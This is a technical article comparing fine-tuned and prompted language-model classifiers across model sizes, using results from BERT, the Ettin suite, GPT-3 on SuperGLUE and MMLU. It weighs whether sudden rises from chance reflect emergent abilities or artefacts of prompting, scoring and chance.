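# Model size thresholds in prompted and fine-tuned language-model classifiers, and what they show about emergent abilities

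## Two ways to make a classifier from a language model

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict missing pieces of text. Text classification means sorting texts under a fixed set of labels, such as positive and negative for film reviews, or world, sports, business and technology for news stories. Engineers can use a language model as a classifier in two main ways. They can fine-tune a model that has already been trained (a "pretrained" model), which means training it further on examples that people have labelled. They can also prompt the model, which means describing the task in words and reading the answer off the model's predictions, without changing the model itself.

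Both methods are still used. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned models of the BERT family, small networks from 2018 and 2019, with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard datasets, two of them made of film reviews. The small models did about as well as the prompted ones, and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. As models get larger, accuracy usually rises gradually with fine-tuning, but with prompting it can be no better than chance up to some size and then rise steeply.

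### One film review, three classifiers

*Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (Gao, Fisch and Chen, 2020) uses the example review "No reason to watch it.", whose correct label is negative. The paper's model was RoBERTa-large, a BERT-style network with about 355 million parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Such a network splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, here a list of 1,024 numbers. Each layer then recomputes every vector using the others, so the final vectors carry information about the context.

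The oldest of the three classifiers has a classification head. The engineer puts a special marker in front of the review and uses the final vector at that marker as a summary of the whole text. The head is a small new output layer that multiplies this vector by one row of weights per label. With two labels and a vector of 1,024 numbers, it has 2,048 weights, all random at the start. A function called softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, turns the two results into probabilities. Training on labelled reviews adjusts the weights to make the correct label more probable. In *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), this changes every weight in the network, not just those in the head. A new review gets the label with the larger output. Nothing in the input describes the task, and the first output means "negative" only because training on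 the labelled examples gave it that meaning.

Prompting without training needs no labelled reviews. The engineer adds a few words with a gap to the review, as in "No reason to watch it. It was ___.", and picks a label word for each class, say "great" for positive and "terrible" for negative. The model scores every word in its vocabulary as a filler for the gap, as it did during pretraining, and the classifier compares only the scores of the two label words. The model's weights don't change. The engineer may also put solved examples in front of the review. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 and made prompting popular. It distinguishes zero-shot prompting (no examples), one-shot (one) and few-shot (as many as fit into the input, typically 10 to 100).

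Training can also use the prompt. The model receives labelled reviews with the same added words and the same gap, and each update makes the right label word more probable. Training may change all the weights, but it adds no new ones because the model already has a layer that scores words. Gao and colleagues call this prompt-based fine-tuning. It follows pattern-exploiting training, a slightly earlier method.

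They ran all three on SST-2, a set of short passages from film reviews:

| Classifier (RoBERTa-large) | Labelled examples | Weights that change | Accuracy on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained prompt | 0 | none | 83.6% |
| Classification head | 32 | all, plus 2,048 new ones | 81.4% |
| Trained prompt | 32 | all | 92.7% |
| Classification head | full training set | all, plus 2,048 new ones | 95.0% |

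Giving every passage the more common label would score 50.9%. With 32 examples, a head that starts from random numbers has very little data to learn what its two outputs mean, and its accuracy varied widely with the choice of examples (a standard deviation of 3.8 points over five draws, against 0.9 for the trained prompt). Training on the full set solves this problem. Film reviews also suit the prompt, because reviewers write things like "It was great" anyway. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours tasks that fit naturally into a fill-in-the-blank form. On telling subjective from objective sentences, the untrained prompt got 51.4%, where guessing gets 50%.

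### The label-word formula

Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, give the clearest statement of how a prompted model yields a label. Let x be the review, and let the prompt turn it into a text with exactly one gap. Write v(y) for the label word of class y, and s(w) for the raw score that the model gives to the word w at the gap. Then

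p(y | x) = exp(s(v(y))) / Σ exp(s(v(y′)))

where the sum runs over the classes y′ only, and not over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the model scores "terrible" at 2.0 and "great" at 0.5. The exponentials are 7.39 and 1.65, so the probability of "negative" is 7.39 / 9.04, or 82%. If "boring" scored 5.0, nothing would change.

Equivalently, one can take the model's probabilities for all words, keep those of the label words, and rescale them to add up to one. The formula therefore returns a label even when neither word is likely. For example, probabilities of 0.0003 for "terrible" and 0.0001 for "great" become 75% and 25%. With two classes, the result depends only on the difference between the two scores. Training on a prompt uses the same formula, and the loss for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct class.

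Scoring label words involves arithmetic similar to that of a classification head. In Gao and colleagues' notation, a label word's score is the product of the model's vector at the gap and the word's output weight vector. A head also computes one such product per class, but its weights start out random, while the weights for "great" and "terrible" already carry those words' associations from pretraining.

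Many answers do not fit into one meaningful word, so the engineer lists the options in the prompt under the letters A, B, C and D and compares the letters' scores. Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*, call such labels semantically empty. When an option runs to several tokens, Brown and colleagues compare the likelihoods of the whole options, usually averaged per token so that length alone does not lower an option's score. Commercial models behind a company's interface often return only text, without comparable scores, so Valdes Gonzalez had them write out the label in a fixed format.

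### Causal and masked models

How a language model was pretrained is separate from how somebody uses it afterwards. People often confuse the two by describing the choice between a head and a prompt as one between "BERT-style" and "GPT-style" models.

A causal language model (GPT-style) learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, write its training loss for a text x₁, …, x_T as

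L(causal) = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over every position t.

A masked language model (BERT-style) learns to fill in tokens that the training procedure has hidden, using the text on both sides:

L(masked) = −Σ log p(xᵢ | the text with the hidden tokens blanked out), summed over the hidden positions i.

In the film review, a causal model has to predict "watch" from "No reason to", while a masked model can also use the "it" that follows. Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of the tokens for prediction, so their model has nothing to predict at most positions in a text, whereas a causal model learns from every position. The networks differ only in their attention pattern. Each vector in a causal model can draw only on tokens to its left, while a vector in a masked model can draw on tokens on both sides. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats causal prediction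 as a special case of masked prediction in which everything to the right is hidden.

Isolating the effect of pretraining requires holding everything else fixed. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of models from 17 million to 1 billion parameters on the same data with the same recipe, so the models in each pair differed only in objective and attention pattern. The masked models were better at classification and the causal ones at generating text. Extra training on the opposite objective did not close the gap. On MNLI, where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a masked model of 400 million parameters beat a causal model of 1 billion that had been given extra training on the masked objective. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues fine-tuned 38 of their own models the same way and also found that masked pretraining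 was generally better for classification, although causal models led for roughly the first 10,000 of 42,000 training steps and were less sensitive to fine-tuning settings.

Both causal and masked models can be either fine-tuned or prompted. The first GPT was a causal model fine-tuned on labelled data, and Devlin and colleagues did the same with BERT, a masked model. GPT-3 is a causal model used through prompts. Prompting a masked model is the least familiar combination. Samuel (2024), in *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners*, tried it with DeBERTa, which has 1.5 billion parameters. With one example in the prompt, DeBERTa averaged 68.4 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. GPT-3 averaged 57.8 at a similar size and 68.9 at 175 billion parameters. These scores don't isolate the effect of the training objective, because DeBERTa's training used more than three times as much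 computation as that of the similarly sized GPT-3. DeBERTa also did much worse at recalling facts, scoring 14.3% against 26.5% on the quiz questions of TriviaQA. But the results do show that masked models can work from a prompt. Fine-tuning the same pretrained DeBERTa gives a SuperGLUE average more than 20 points higher than prompting it.

### Measures of scale, tests and chance

"Bigger" has at least three meanings in this literature. The simplest is having more parameters. The smaller of the two original BERT models has 110 million, and the eight GPT-3 models range from 125 million to 175 billion. Another is using more training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate it at six operations per parameter per token, two for making a prediction and about four for calculating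 how to adjust the parameters. By this estimate, training the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took about 3 × 10²³ operations.

Pretraining loss is the average of −log p over the tokens that the model had to predict, where p is the probability it gave the right token. A loss of 2 means that p is about one in seven (as a geometric mean). Loss falls smoothly with scale. In Kaplan and colleagues' fits, doubling the parameter count multiplies loss by 0.95, provided that data and training time are not the bottleneck. Loss is useful because it combines size and training in one number. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that models of different sizes with equal loss scored equally on 12 tasks when they shared the same training text, tokenizer and architecture. Losses from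 different set-ups are not comparable, especially between causal and masked models, which predict from different amounts of context.

Three collections of tests come up again and again:

- GLUE consists of judgements about a sentence or a pair of sentences, such as whether a review is positive or whether two questions mean the same.
- SuperGLUE has eight harder tasks, among them yes/no questions about a passage and Word-in-Context (WiC), where the model must tell whether a word has the same sense in two sentences.
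- MMLU is a multiple-choice examination with four options per question in 57 subjects, from history and law to mathematics; one question is about the side effects of creatine.

Chance level is the score that guessing would earn, such as 25% on MMLU or 50% on a balanced yes/no task. It depends on the mix of labels and on the scoring rule. On MRPC, a GLUE task about paraphrases, always giving the more common answer earns 81.2 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, so a score of 80 is no evidence that a model can recognize paraphrases. Small tests make it even harder to tell whether a model beats chance, because guessing on 400 four-option questions routinely scores about two points above or below 25%.

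### Emergent abilities

A sudden rise from chance is usually called emergence, a name that comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper calls an ability emergent if small models lack it, large models have it, and extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted it. On a graph of accuracy against scale, the curve stays near chance up to a critical point and then rises well above chance. Wei, Tay and colleagues measure scale by training compute or parameter count, which give curves of similar shape. They warn that the critical point is not a fixed property of the ability, since better training data, for instance, may lower it.

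Absence in small models and failure of extrapolation are separate conditions, though Wei and colleagues infer the second from the first ("thus"). The inference is too quick, because a flat accuracy curve shows only that accuracy did not improve. Another measure may have been improving, and in six of their own tasks the probability that small models assigned to the correct answer did improve while accuracy stayed close to random. They reply that this improvement neither explains the jump in accuracy nor predicts the scale at which it will occur.

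Whether an ability counts as emergent also depends on the method. In their main set of examples, Wei and colleagues use the term for the ability to perform a task *via few-shot prompting*, and the same task may show no jump when the models are fine-tuned.

Suppose that, on one task and within one model family, fine-tuned classifiers improve gradually with size over the same range in which prompted classifiers stay at chance and then jump. The small models may already have had the ability, with the prompt failing to bring it out, but fine-tuning also teaches, so the labelled examples may have supplied what was missing. The jump could come from the model, the wording of the prompt, the scoring rule, or random variation in a single training run, and each explanation leads to a different forecast. If the model itself changes abruptly at some size, larger models may show further unexpected changes.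 If most of the jump comes from the prompt and the scoring rule, further scaling should bring small, predictable gains.

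## Fine-tuned classifiers: accuracy against size

With plenty of labelled examples, fine-tuned classifiers usually become more accurate as model size increases, though each increase tends to help less than the one before. Devlin and colleagues reported this pattern in the original BERT paper, where they pretrained six models of various sizes in the same way and averaged five fine-tuning runs for each. Accuracy on MNLI was 77.9% for the smallest model, which had 3 layers, then 80.6, 81.9, 84.4 and 85.7%, and 86.6% for the largest, which had 24 layers and 340 million parameters. As accuracy rose, pretraining loss fell from 1.76 to 1.17. Parameter count does not explain all of the rise in accuracy, because the models at 80.6% and 81.9% are the same size and differ only in the number of attention heads per layer.

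The two models that Devlin and colleagues released, with 110 and 340 million parameters, are 2.5 points apart on average over eight GLUE tasks. The larger one gained

- 8.4 points on CoLA (is this sentence acceptable English?)
- 3.7 on RTE (does one sentence follow from another?)
- 2.2 on QNLI (does this sentence answer the question?)
- 2.1 on MNLI
- 1.4 on SST-2
- 0.9 on QQP (do two questions mean the same?)
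- 0.7 on STS-B (how similar are two sentences?)
- 0.4 on MRPC.

Devlin and colleagues conclude that size helps most where training data is scarce. The gains on CoLA and RTE, which have 8,500 and 2,500 training examples, fit that conclusion, but STS-B and MRPC are about as small and gained least. The comparison also slightly favours the larger model. Its training was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they ran it several times and kept the run that did best on held-out data.

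### The small BERT models

*Well-Read Students Learn Better* (Turc, Chang and colleagues, 2019) extended the range downwards with 24 BERT models of 4 to 110 million parameters. Google's download page for these models, *BERT Miniatures*, gives GLUE test scores for four of them. The last two rows show the original BERT models.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | MNLI | SST-2 | RTE | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
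| Tiny | 4.4M | 2 | 70.2 | 83.2 | 57.2 | 0.0 |
| Mini | 11.3M | 4 | 74.8 | 85.9 | 57.9 | 0.0 |
| Small | 29.1M | 4 | 77.6 | 89.7 | 61.8 | 27.8 |
| Medium | 41.7M | 8 | 80.0 | 89.6 | 62.2 | 38.0 |
| Base | 110M | 12 | 84.6 | 93.5 | 66.4 | 52.1 |
| Large | 340M | 24 | 86.7 | 94.9 | 70.1 | 60.5 |

MNLI has three labels, so random guessing would be about 33% accurate. A model with 4.4 million parameters reaches 70%. If fine-tuning fails on this task below some size, that size is smaller than any model in the table.

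The curve depends on pretraining. Extra parameters helped much less when Turc and colleagues trained the same networks from random weights. Pretrained models also make better use of depth than of width. On SST-2, a six-layer model with 35 million parameters did far better than a two-layer model with 39 million. A better training method can outweigh a large difference in size. On sentiment labels for Amazon book reviews, Mini matched a fine-tuned BERT-large, which has about 30 times as many parameters, after learning to reproduce the larger model's output probabilities on millions of unlabelled reviews.

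### The Ettin suite

The cleanest size curve comes from the Ettin suite of July 2025, the six matched pairs of models with which Weller and colleagues compared masked and causal pretraining. Their accuracies on MNLI after fine-tuning were:

| Parameters | Masked | Causal | Causal, then masked | Masked, then causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17M | 79.5 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 78.8 |
| 32M | 83.4 | 80.4 | 80.9 | 82.6 |
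| 68M | 87.0 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 85.8 |
| 150M | 89.2 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 86.8 |
| 400M | 91.3 | 88.2 | 87.6 | 89.4 |
| 1B | 91.8 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 90.5 |

The masked and causal models both improve with each increase in size, and both gain 12.3 points from the smallest model to the largest. At the same size, the masked models lead by 1.9 to 3.6 points. From 68 million parameters up, each masked model also beats the causal model one size larger, so on this task, using masked instead of causal pretraining improves accuracy more than doubling the model's size does.

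The last two columns show models that Weller and colleagues trained on the opposite objective for 50 billion tokens, after pretraining on up to 2 trillion. Causal models barely improved with the extra masked training, and the two largest got worse. Masked models lost 0.7 to 2.4 points with the extra causal training but stayed ahead of the models that had been causal from the start. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had found the opposite, that starting with causal training and switching to masked training works best. Weller and colleagues suspect the difference comes from that study's much shorter pretraining (100 billion tokens), since causal training gets more out of a small amount of text. That is plausible, but neither team tested it by varying the length of pretraining.

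The 1B models were trained on only a third as much text as the others, because computing time ran out, so the last step of the curve probably understates the effect of size. Weller and colleagues also tried 160 combinations of fine-tuning settings and kept the best score for each task. Their scores are what a model can reach with careful tuning, and an ordinary run may score much lower.

The suite also shows roughly how much a better training recipe can raise accuracy at a given size. Its 68M masked model scored 87.0%, compared with 86.3% in the same evaluation for the original BERT-large, which has five times as many parameters.

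### Gain per doubling

The Ettin sizes are not evenly spaced, so comparing the steps requires a common unit. If accuracy goes from a₁ to a₂ as the parameter count goes from n₁ to n₂, the gain per doubling is

g = (a₂ − a₁) / log₂(n₂ / n₁).

The two smallest models have 16.8 and 31.9 million parameters, a difference of 0.93 doublings. The masked model gains 3.9 points between these sizes, or 4.2 points per doubling. The table lists the gain per doubling for every step, along with the share of the remaining errors that each doubling removes.

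| Step | Masked, points | Causal, points | Masked, errors removed | Causal, errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17M to 32M | 4.2 | 3.0 | 20% | 13% |
| 32M to 68M | 3.3 | 3.2 | 20% | 16% |
| 68M to 150M | 1.9 | 1.5 | 15% | 9% |
| 150M to 400M | 1.5 | 1.8 | 14% | 13% |
| 400M to 1B | 0.4 | 1.2 | 4% | 11% |

For the causal models, the gain in accuracy shrinks from about 3 points to about 1, but the share of errors removed stays between 9% and 16% with no clear trend. Most of the flattening occurs because removing a similar share of fewer errors adds fewer points. The masked models do slow down, especially in the last step. They are closer to the ceiling, which is probably below 100% because people also disagree about some of these sentence pairs.

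Part of the steepness at the small end comes from counting the parameters in the table that turns tokens into vectors. In the 17M model, that table holds 12.9 million parameters, and the rest of the model has only 3.9 million. With the table excluded from the count, the masked models gain 2.3, 2.0, 1.6, 1.3 and 0.3 points per doubling, a much gentler decline.

We can run a small test of predictability by extrapolating from the three smallest models of each kind. If errors had kept falling at the same rate, accuracy at 1B would have been 94.6% for the masked model and 91.5% for the causal one. An emergent ability would have to exceed this extrapolation, but both models fell short of it, at 91.8% and 89.9%.

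### Steep rises among small models

In the table of small BERT models, the CoLA column does look like a threshold. The score is 0.0 for the two smallest models, then rises to 27.8 and 38.0. It is the correlation between predicted and correct labels, multiplied by 100, and it is zero for a classifier that gives every sentence the same label. If emergence means that scores stay flat and then rise, as it is usually pictured, the ability to judge grammar would emerge between 11 and 29 million parameters in a *fine-tuned* model.

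Weller and colleagues fine-tuned Mini and Small again as baselines for their own models and scored 33.9 and 44.8 on CoLA, compared with Google's 0.0 and 27.8. The gap between the two sizes shrank from 27.8 points to 10.9. Google trained for 4 passes over the data, while Weller and colleagues allowed up to 12 on this task. Longer training is the most likely reason for the difference, though other settings also changed. Picking the best of 160 runs raises a score a little, but hardly by 34 points. Mini, with 11 million parameters, could learn something about grammaticality, but it did not do so with Google's training settings.

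RTE accuracy also rises steeply in one place, by 9.1 points between the Ettin masked models with 32 and 68 million parameters. From smallest to largest, the six models score 69.0, 74.7, 83.8, 87.7, 92.8 and 93.1. The number of layers nearly doubles at the steep step, from 10 to 19, which may explain some of the rise, given what Turc and colleagues found about depth. On SST-2, the same models never gain more than 2.4 points in a step. Weller and colleagues began RTE training from models they had already fine-tuned on MNLI, whose 392,000 examples require almost the same judgement. Mini scored 67.1 on RTE with this extra training, against 57.9 in Google's evaluation. In both evaluations, RTE accuracy starts above chance, which is about 50%.

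### Where fine-tuning stays at chance

Small fine-tuned models fail some tasks at every size tested. On WNLI, a GLUE task about what a pronoun refers to, Google's four models all score 62.3. Identical scores over a tenfold range of sizes suggest that the models learned nothing from the text and gave the same answers. Devlin and colleagues excluded WNLI as problematic, so its scores are weak evidence about the effect of size. The failure is less obvious on MRPC, where Tiny and Mini both have an F1 score of 81.1, about what a model would get by always answering "paraphrase".

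Lack of examples is a more common cause, and an overall score can hide its effect. *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (2026) reports a fine-tuned masked model with an F1 of zero on anger, fear and surprise, meaning it never applied those labels correctly. The model scored higher on emotions with many examples. *Half a Percent* (2026), a write-up from a course at Central European University, found the same problem in consumer complaints sorted into 113 categories, 37 of which had fewer than 50 training examples. A causal model with 494 million parameters scored above zero on nine more categories than a masked model with 149 million, although their overall accuracies were almost equal (57.0% and 56.6%). A rare class can therefore have something like its own size threshold even when overall accuracy barely changes. However, the causal model was also pretrained on nine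 times as much text, so its size may not be the reason for the difference.

Training can also fail. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, put classification heads on causal models and trained them with LoRA, a method that freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to the layers. On AG News, which has four topics, Llama-3.2-1B scored 23.9%, slightly below guessing. With added matrices of twice the rank (roughly, twice as many new weights), the same model scored 92.0%. Llama-3.2-3B failed in three of four runs on one patent dataset and in one of four on another, although the runs on each dataset differed only in random seed. Yousefiramandi and Cooney leave failed runs out of their averages and advise others to do the same. Such averages give the accuracy of successful runs, which is reasonable to report, but a curve of accuracy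 against size based on them doesn't show how often a given size fails.

In one variant of the classifier, they put a new token in front of the text and predicted the label from that token's vector. The score fell to 0.30 on five patent categories and to zero on a task with several labels per document. They attribute this to limited training, but the cause is probably the token's position. A token at the front of a causal model cannot use the text that follows it, so its vector is the same for every document and the classification head gives every document the same answer.

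### Trained causal models against trained masked models

As *Half a Percent* points out, most evidence that masked models are better classifiers comes from comparing a fine-tuned masked model with a prompted causal one, so the models differ both in how they were pretrained and in whether they were fine-tuned. Ettin avoids this problem. Devlin and colleagues also avoided it, on a small scale, by pretraining a causal version of their 110M model on the same text. The causal version scored 82.1% on MNLI, against 83.9% for the closest masked version, and 77.5% on MRPC, against 86.5%.

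In practice, engineers choose among models that also differ in size and pretraining, and the masked models' advantage mostly disappears in such comparisons. Yousefiramandi and Cooney fine-tuned both kinds of model on the same patent data. On the five-category task, Llama-3.2-3B with a classification head reached an F1 of 0.860, against 0.852 for ModernBERT-base, a recent masked model with 149 million parameters. On the task with several labels per document, Llama scored 0.785 and ModernBERT-base 0.806. Neither difference means much, because a repeat run of the same Llama configuration on the multi-label task gave 0.858. Llama therefore roughly matched ModernBERT-base, but with about 20 times as many parameters.

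Size made no visible difference among their causal models. At the larger LoRA rank, the five-category scores were 0.847 for 1B, 0.849 for 3B, 0.826 for 7B and 0.85 for 8B. The whole dataset has only 2,252 documents, so the amount of labelled data may have limited the scores. On the much larger set of consumer complaints, *Half a Percent* found that scores rose with size, from 57.0% at 0.5B to 58.3% at 1.5B and 58.7% at 3B, or about 0.7 points per doubling. *Decoders Laugh as Loud as Encoders* (2025) tested a far larger model, fine-tuned GPT-4o, which scored an F1 of 0.852 on a humour task, statistically indistinguishable from RoBERTa's score.

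The way a fine-tuned causal model outputs its label affects accuracy more when the model is small. In *DECSELFMASK* (2026), a study on medical text, Llama3-1B scored 11.2 F1 points higher with a classification head than with standard fine-tuning, in which the model generates the label as text. For Qwen3-1.7B the difference was 2.4 points. Sood and Savelka (2026), in *Punching Above Their Weight*, tested this over a wider range, with four Qwen3 models on multiple-choice tasks. Their head scores each answer option separately, and the option with the highest score becomes the model's answer.

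| Accuracy with a head | Guessing | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (how does this scene continue?) | 25 | 81.0 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 95.6 |
| WinoGrande (which noun fits the gap?) | 50 | 70.8 | 78.2 | 87.2 | 89.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science questions) | 25 | 63.6 | 79.6 | 88.3 | 91.1 |

These tasks are harder than most of GLUE, and accuracy keeps improving up to larger sizes. On HellaSwag, the gain per doubling shrinks as usual, from 6.6 points to 2.8 and then 1.4. WinoGrande is an exception. Its gain per doubling rises from 4.9 to 7.3 points before falling to 2.3, so the fine-tuned curve steepens for a while, though it starts well above chance.

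Sood and Savelka also fine-tuned the same models to answer with the letter of the right option. The letter format lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points on four of the five tasks at 0.6B, but made no significant difference on any task from 4B upwards. Before fine-tuning, the 0.6B model picked the right letter on HellaSwag 25.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. After training on 39,905 examples in the letter format, it picked the right letter 78.5% of the time.

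## Prompted models: accuracy against size

On some tasks, the accuracy of prompted models rises from the smallest models upwards, as it does with fine-tuning. On others, it stays at chance over a fiftyfold range of sizes and then climbs. The best-known measurements date from 2020 to 2022 and cover GPT-3 and the models that followed it. Far smaller models now pass some of the same tests, but the debate about emergence began with these measurements.

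### GPT-3 on SuperGLUE

Brown and colleagues gave the SuperGLUE tasks to all eight GPT-3 models, with 32 solved examples in the prompt, or as many as fitted. For most tasks they drew new examples for every question. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, collected the scores in one table, and the most telling columns are these:

| Parameters | Average of eight tasks | COPA | RTE | WiC |
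|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 50.1 | 67.0 | 52.3 | 49.8 |
| 350M | 56.2 | 64.0 | 48.4 | 55.0 |
| 760M | 56.8 | 72.0 | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| 1.3B | 60.0 | 77.0 | 50.9 | 53.0 |
| 2.7B | 64.3 | 83.0 | 56.3 | 51.6 |
| 6.7B | 63.6 | 83.0 | 49.5 | 53.1 |
| 13B | 66.9 | 86.0 | 60.6 | 51.1 |
| 175B | 73.2 | 92.0 | 72.9 | 55.3 |

In COPA, a model chooses which of two sentences is the more likely cause or effect of a third. Random guessing would score 50% on this task, as it would on RTE (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and WiC (deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences).

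The average rises by 23.1 points over 10.5 doublings of size, or 2.2 points per doubling. The largest gain in the table is the last, from 13 to 175 billion parameters, but that step covers 3.75 doublings, so it amounts to only 1.7 points per doubling. The average dips only at 6.7B, mostly because the RTE score falls from 56.3 to 49.5. All eight tasks have equal weight, so that fall lowers the average by 0.85 points, slightly more than the whole dip.

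Brown and colleagues describe the effect of size as relatively smooth for most tasks, and the average over the eight tasks rises smoothly. However, an average can rise smoothly even if every task jumps, as long as the jumps come at different sizes. Among the individual tasks, COPA improves over most of the range, WiC does not improve, and RTE stays around 50% up to 6.7B parameters, then reaches 60.6% at 13B and 72.9% at 175B.

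### Scores that guessing could produce

Some of these differences are too small to mean anything. If a model guesses on n questions with two equally likely answers, the standard error of its accuracy is

SE = √(0.5 × 0.5 / n),

and about 95% of guessing models will score within 1.96 standard errors of 50%.

*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) lists 278 examples in the RTE development set, the part with public answers that produced the scores above. The copy distributed by Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets, has 277. GPT-3's score must be based on 277 examples, because 202 correct answers out of 277 make 72.9%, while no whole number of correct answers out of 278 does. With 277 examples, the standard error is 3.0 points.

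| Task | Questions | Range for 95% of guessing models | GPT-3 sizes outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 277 | 44.1 to 55.9 | 2.7B, 13B, 175B |
| WiC | 638 | 46.1 to 53.9 | 350M, 175B |
| COPA | 100 | 40.2 to 59.8 | all eight |

On RTE, the 13B and 175B models clearly did better than guessing. Guessing would produce a score at least as far from 50% as the 13B model's less than once in a thousand tries. The 2.7B model's 56.3% may be due to chance. Guessing produces a score at least that far from 50% about once in 25 tries, and there were six chances for this among the six smallest models. The next larger model scored 49.5%. Wang and colleagues describe the 56% that early GLUE systems scored on RTE as "near random-chance".

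A model that scores inside the range may still have learned something. With 277 questions, a model whose true accuracy was 54% would score inside it about three times out of four. True accuracy could therefore rise slowly, by a few points, over the flat part of the RTE curve.

WiC has two scores slightly above the range, 55.0% at 350M and 55.3% at 175B. Size is unlikely to explain them, because the larger model has 500 times as many parameters and the five models in between all scored lower than both. On the separate test set of 1,400 questions, the largest model scored 49.4%. Wei and colleagues also conclude that the small advantage on the development set did not come from scale.

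Brown and colleagues report zero accuracy on WiC for the GPT-3 models when the prompt contains no solved examples. Always giving the same answer would score about 50%, so the zero must come from how they posed or scored the questions. Samuel replaces the zero with 50.0 when comparing models, which raises the 1.3B model's average without examples from 49.6 to 55.9.

On COPA, even the smallest GPT-3 model beats guessing. Accuracy drops from 67% to 64% at 350 million parameters, a difference of three questions out of 100. If GPT-3 has a size threshold on COPA, it is below 125 million parameters.

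The threshold on RTE depends on how many solved examples the prompt contains. With none, the 13B and 175B models score almost the same, 62.8% and 63.5%. With one, the 13B model drops to 56.3%, barely distinguishable from guessing, and the 175B model reaches 70.4%. The threshold would therefore appear to be 13B in a test without examples and 175B in a test with one.

Fine-tuned models did not have this difficulty with either task. The best system in Schick and Schütze's comparison, a model of 11 billion parameters fine-tuned on the full training sets, scored 92.5% on RTE and 76.9% on WiC. The smallest Ettin model, with 17 million parameters, scored 69.0% on RTE after fine-tuning, the same as the test-set score of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. The Ettin model was trained on nearly 400,000 labelled sentence pairs and GPT-3 was given 32, so their equal scores are little evidence of which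 model is better, but they show that the task itself does not require billions of parameters.

### The first MMLU experiment

The most cited example of a threshold comes from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, in which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. They collected 15,908 questions from practice exams and similar sources and kept 14,079 for the test. Each prompt named the subject, gave up to five solved questions, and ended with the new question followed by "Answer:". The model's answer was whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gave the highest probability.

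The experiment used four GPT-3 models, available through OpenAI's paid interface as Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci. The paper calls them Small, Medium, Large and X-Large and gives their sizes as 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters. These labels are easy to confuse with those in Brown and colleagues' paper, where "GPT-3 Small" is the model with 125 million parameters.

The sizes are probably wrong too. OpenAI had not published the models' sizes, so EleutherAI, an open-model research group, ran the four models on standard tests and compared their scores with those in the GPT-3 paper. On HellaSwag, for example, Ada scored 43.4%, against 43.6% for the 350M model, and Babbage scored 54.5%, against 54.7% for the 1.3B model. Curie scored 68.5%, closer to the 6.7B model's 67.4% than to the 13B model's 70.9%. EleutherAI concluded that the four sizes were about 350M, 1.3B, 6.7B and 175B, but cautioned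 that this "isn't ironclad evidence".

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested fine-tuned models. They trained two masked models, RoBERTa-base and ALBERT-xxlarge, and one causal model, GPT-2, on multiple-choice questions from other datasets and about 1,800 MMLU questions outside the test set. The last model family, UnifiedQA, is a version of Google's T5 that its developers had fine-tuned on other question-answering datasets but not on MMLU. T5 reads text in both directions and writes out its answer, and Hendrycks and colleagues took the option that shared the most tokens with that answer as the model's choice.

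| Model | Parameters | Method | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 2.7B stated, probably 350M | prompted | 25.9 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 6.7B stated, probably 1.3B | prompted | 24.9 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 13B stated, probably 6.7B | prompted | 26.0 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175B | prompted | 43.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125M | fine-tuned | 27.9 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 223M | fine-tuned | 27.1 |
| GPT-2 | 1.6B | fine-tuned | 32.4 |
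| UnifiedQA | 60M | fine-tuned on other datasets | 29.3 |
| UnifiedQA | 3B | fine-tuned on other datasets | 43.7 |
| UnifiedQA | 11B | fine-tuned on other datasets | 48.9 |

With 14,079 questions, the standard error for guessing is under 0.4 percentage points. Ada and Curie score slightly further above 25% than random guessing usually would, but this is weak evidence of knowledge. A model that always chose the same letter would also beat 25% if that letter were correct slightly more often than the others.

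The results by field also suggest letter preferences. On the social sciences, Ada scored 30.9% and Babbage 21.6%. The field has 12 subjects with at least 100 questions each, so Ada's score is too far above chance, and Babbage's too far below it, to be luck. Small models have trouble answering by letter at all, whatever they know about the subject.

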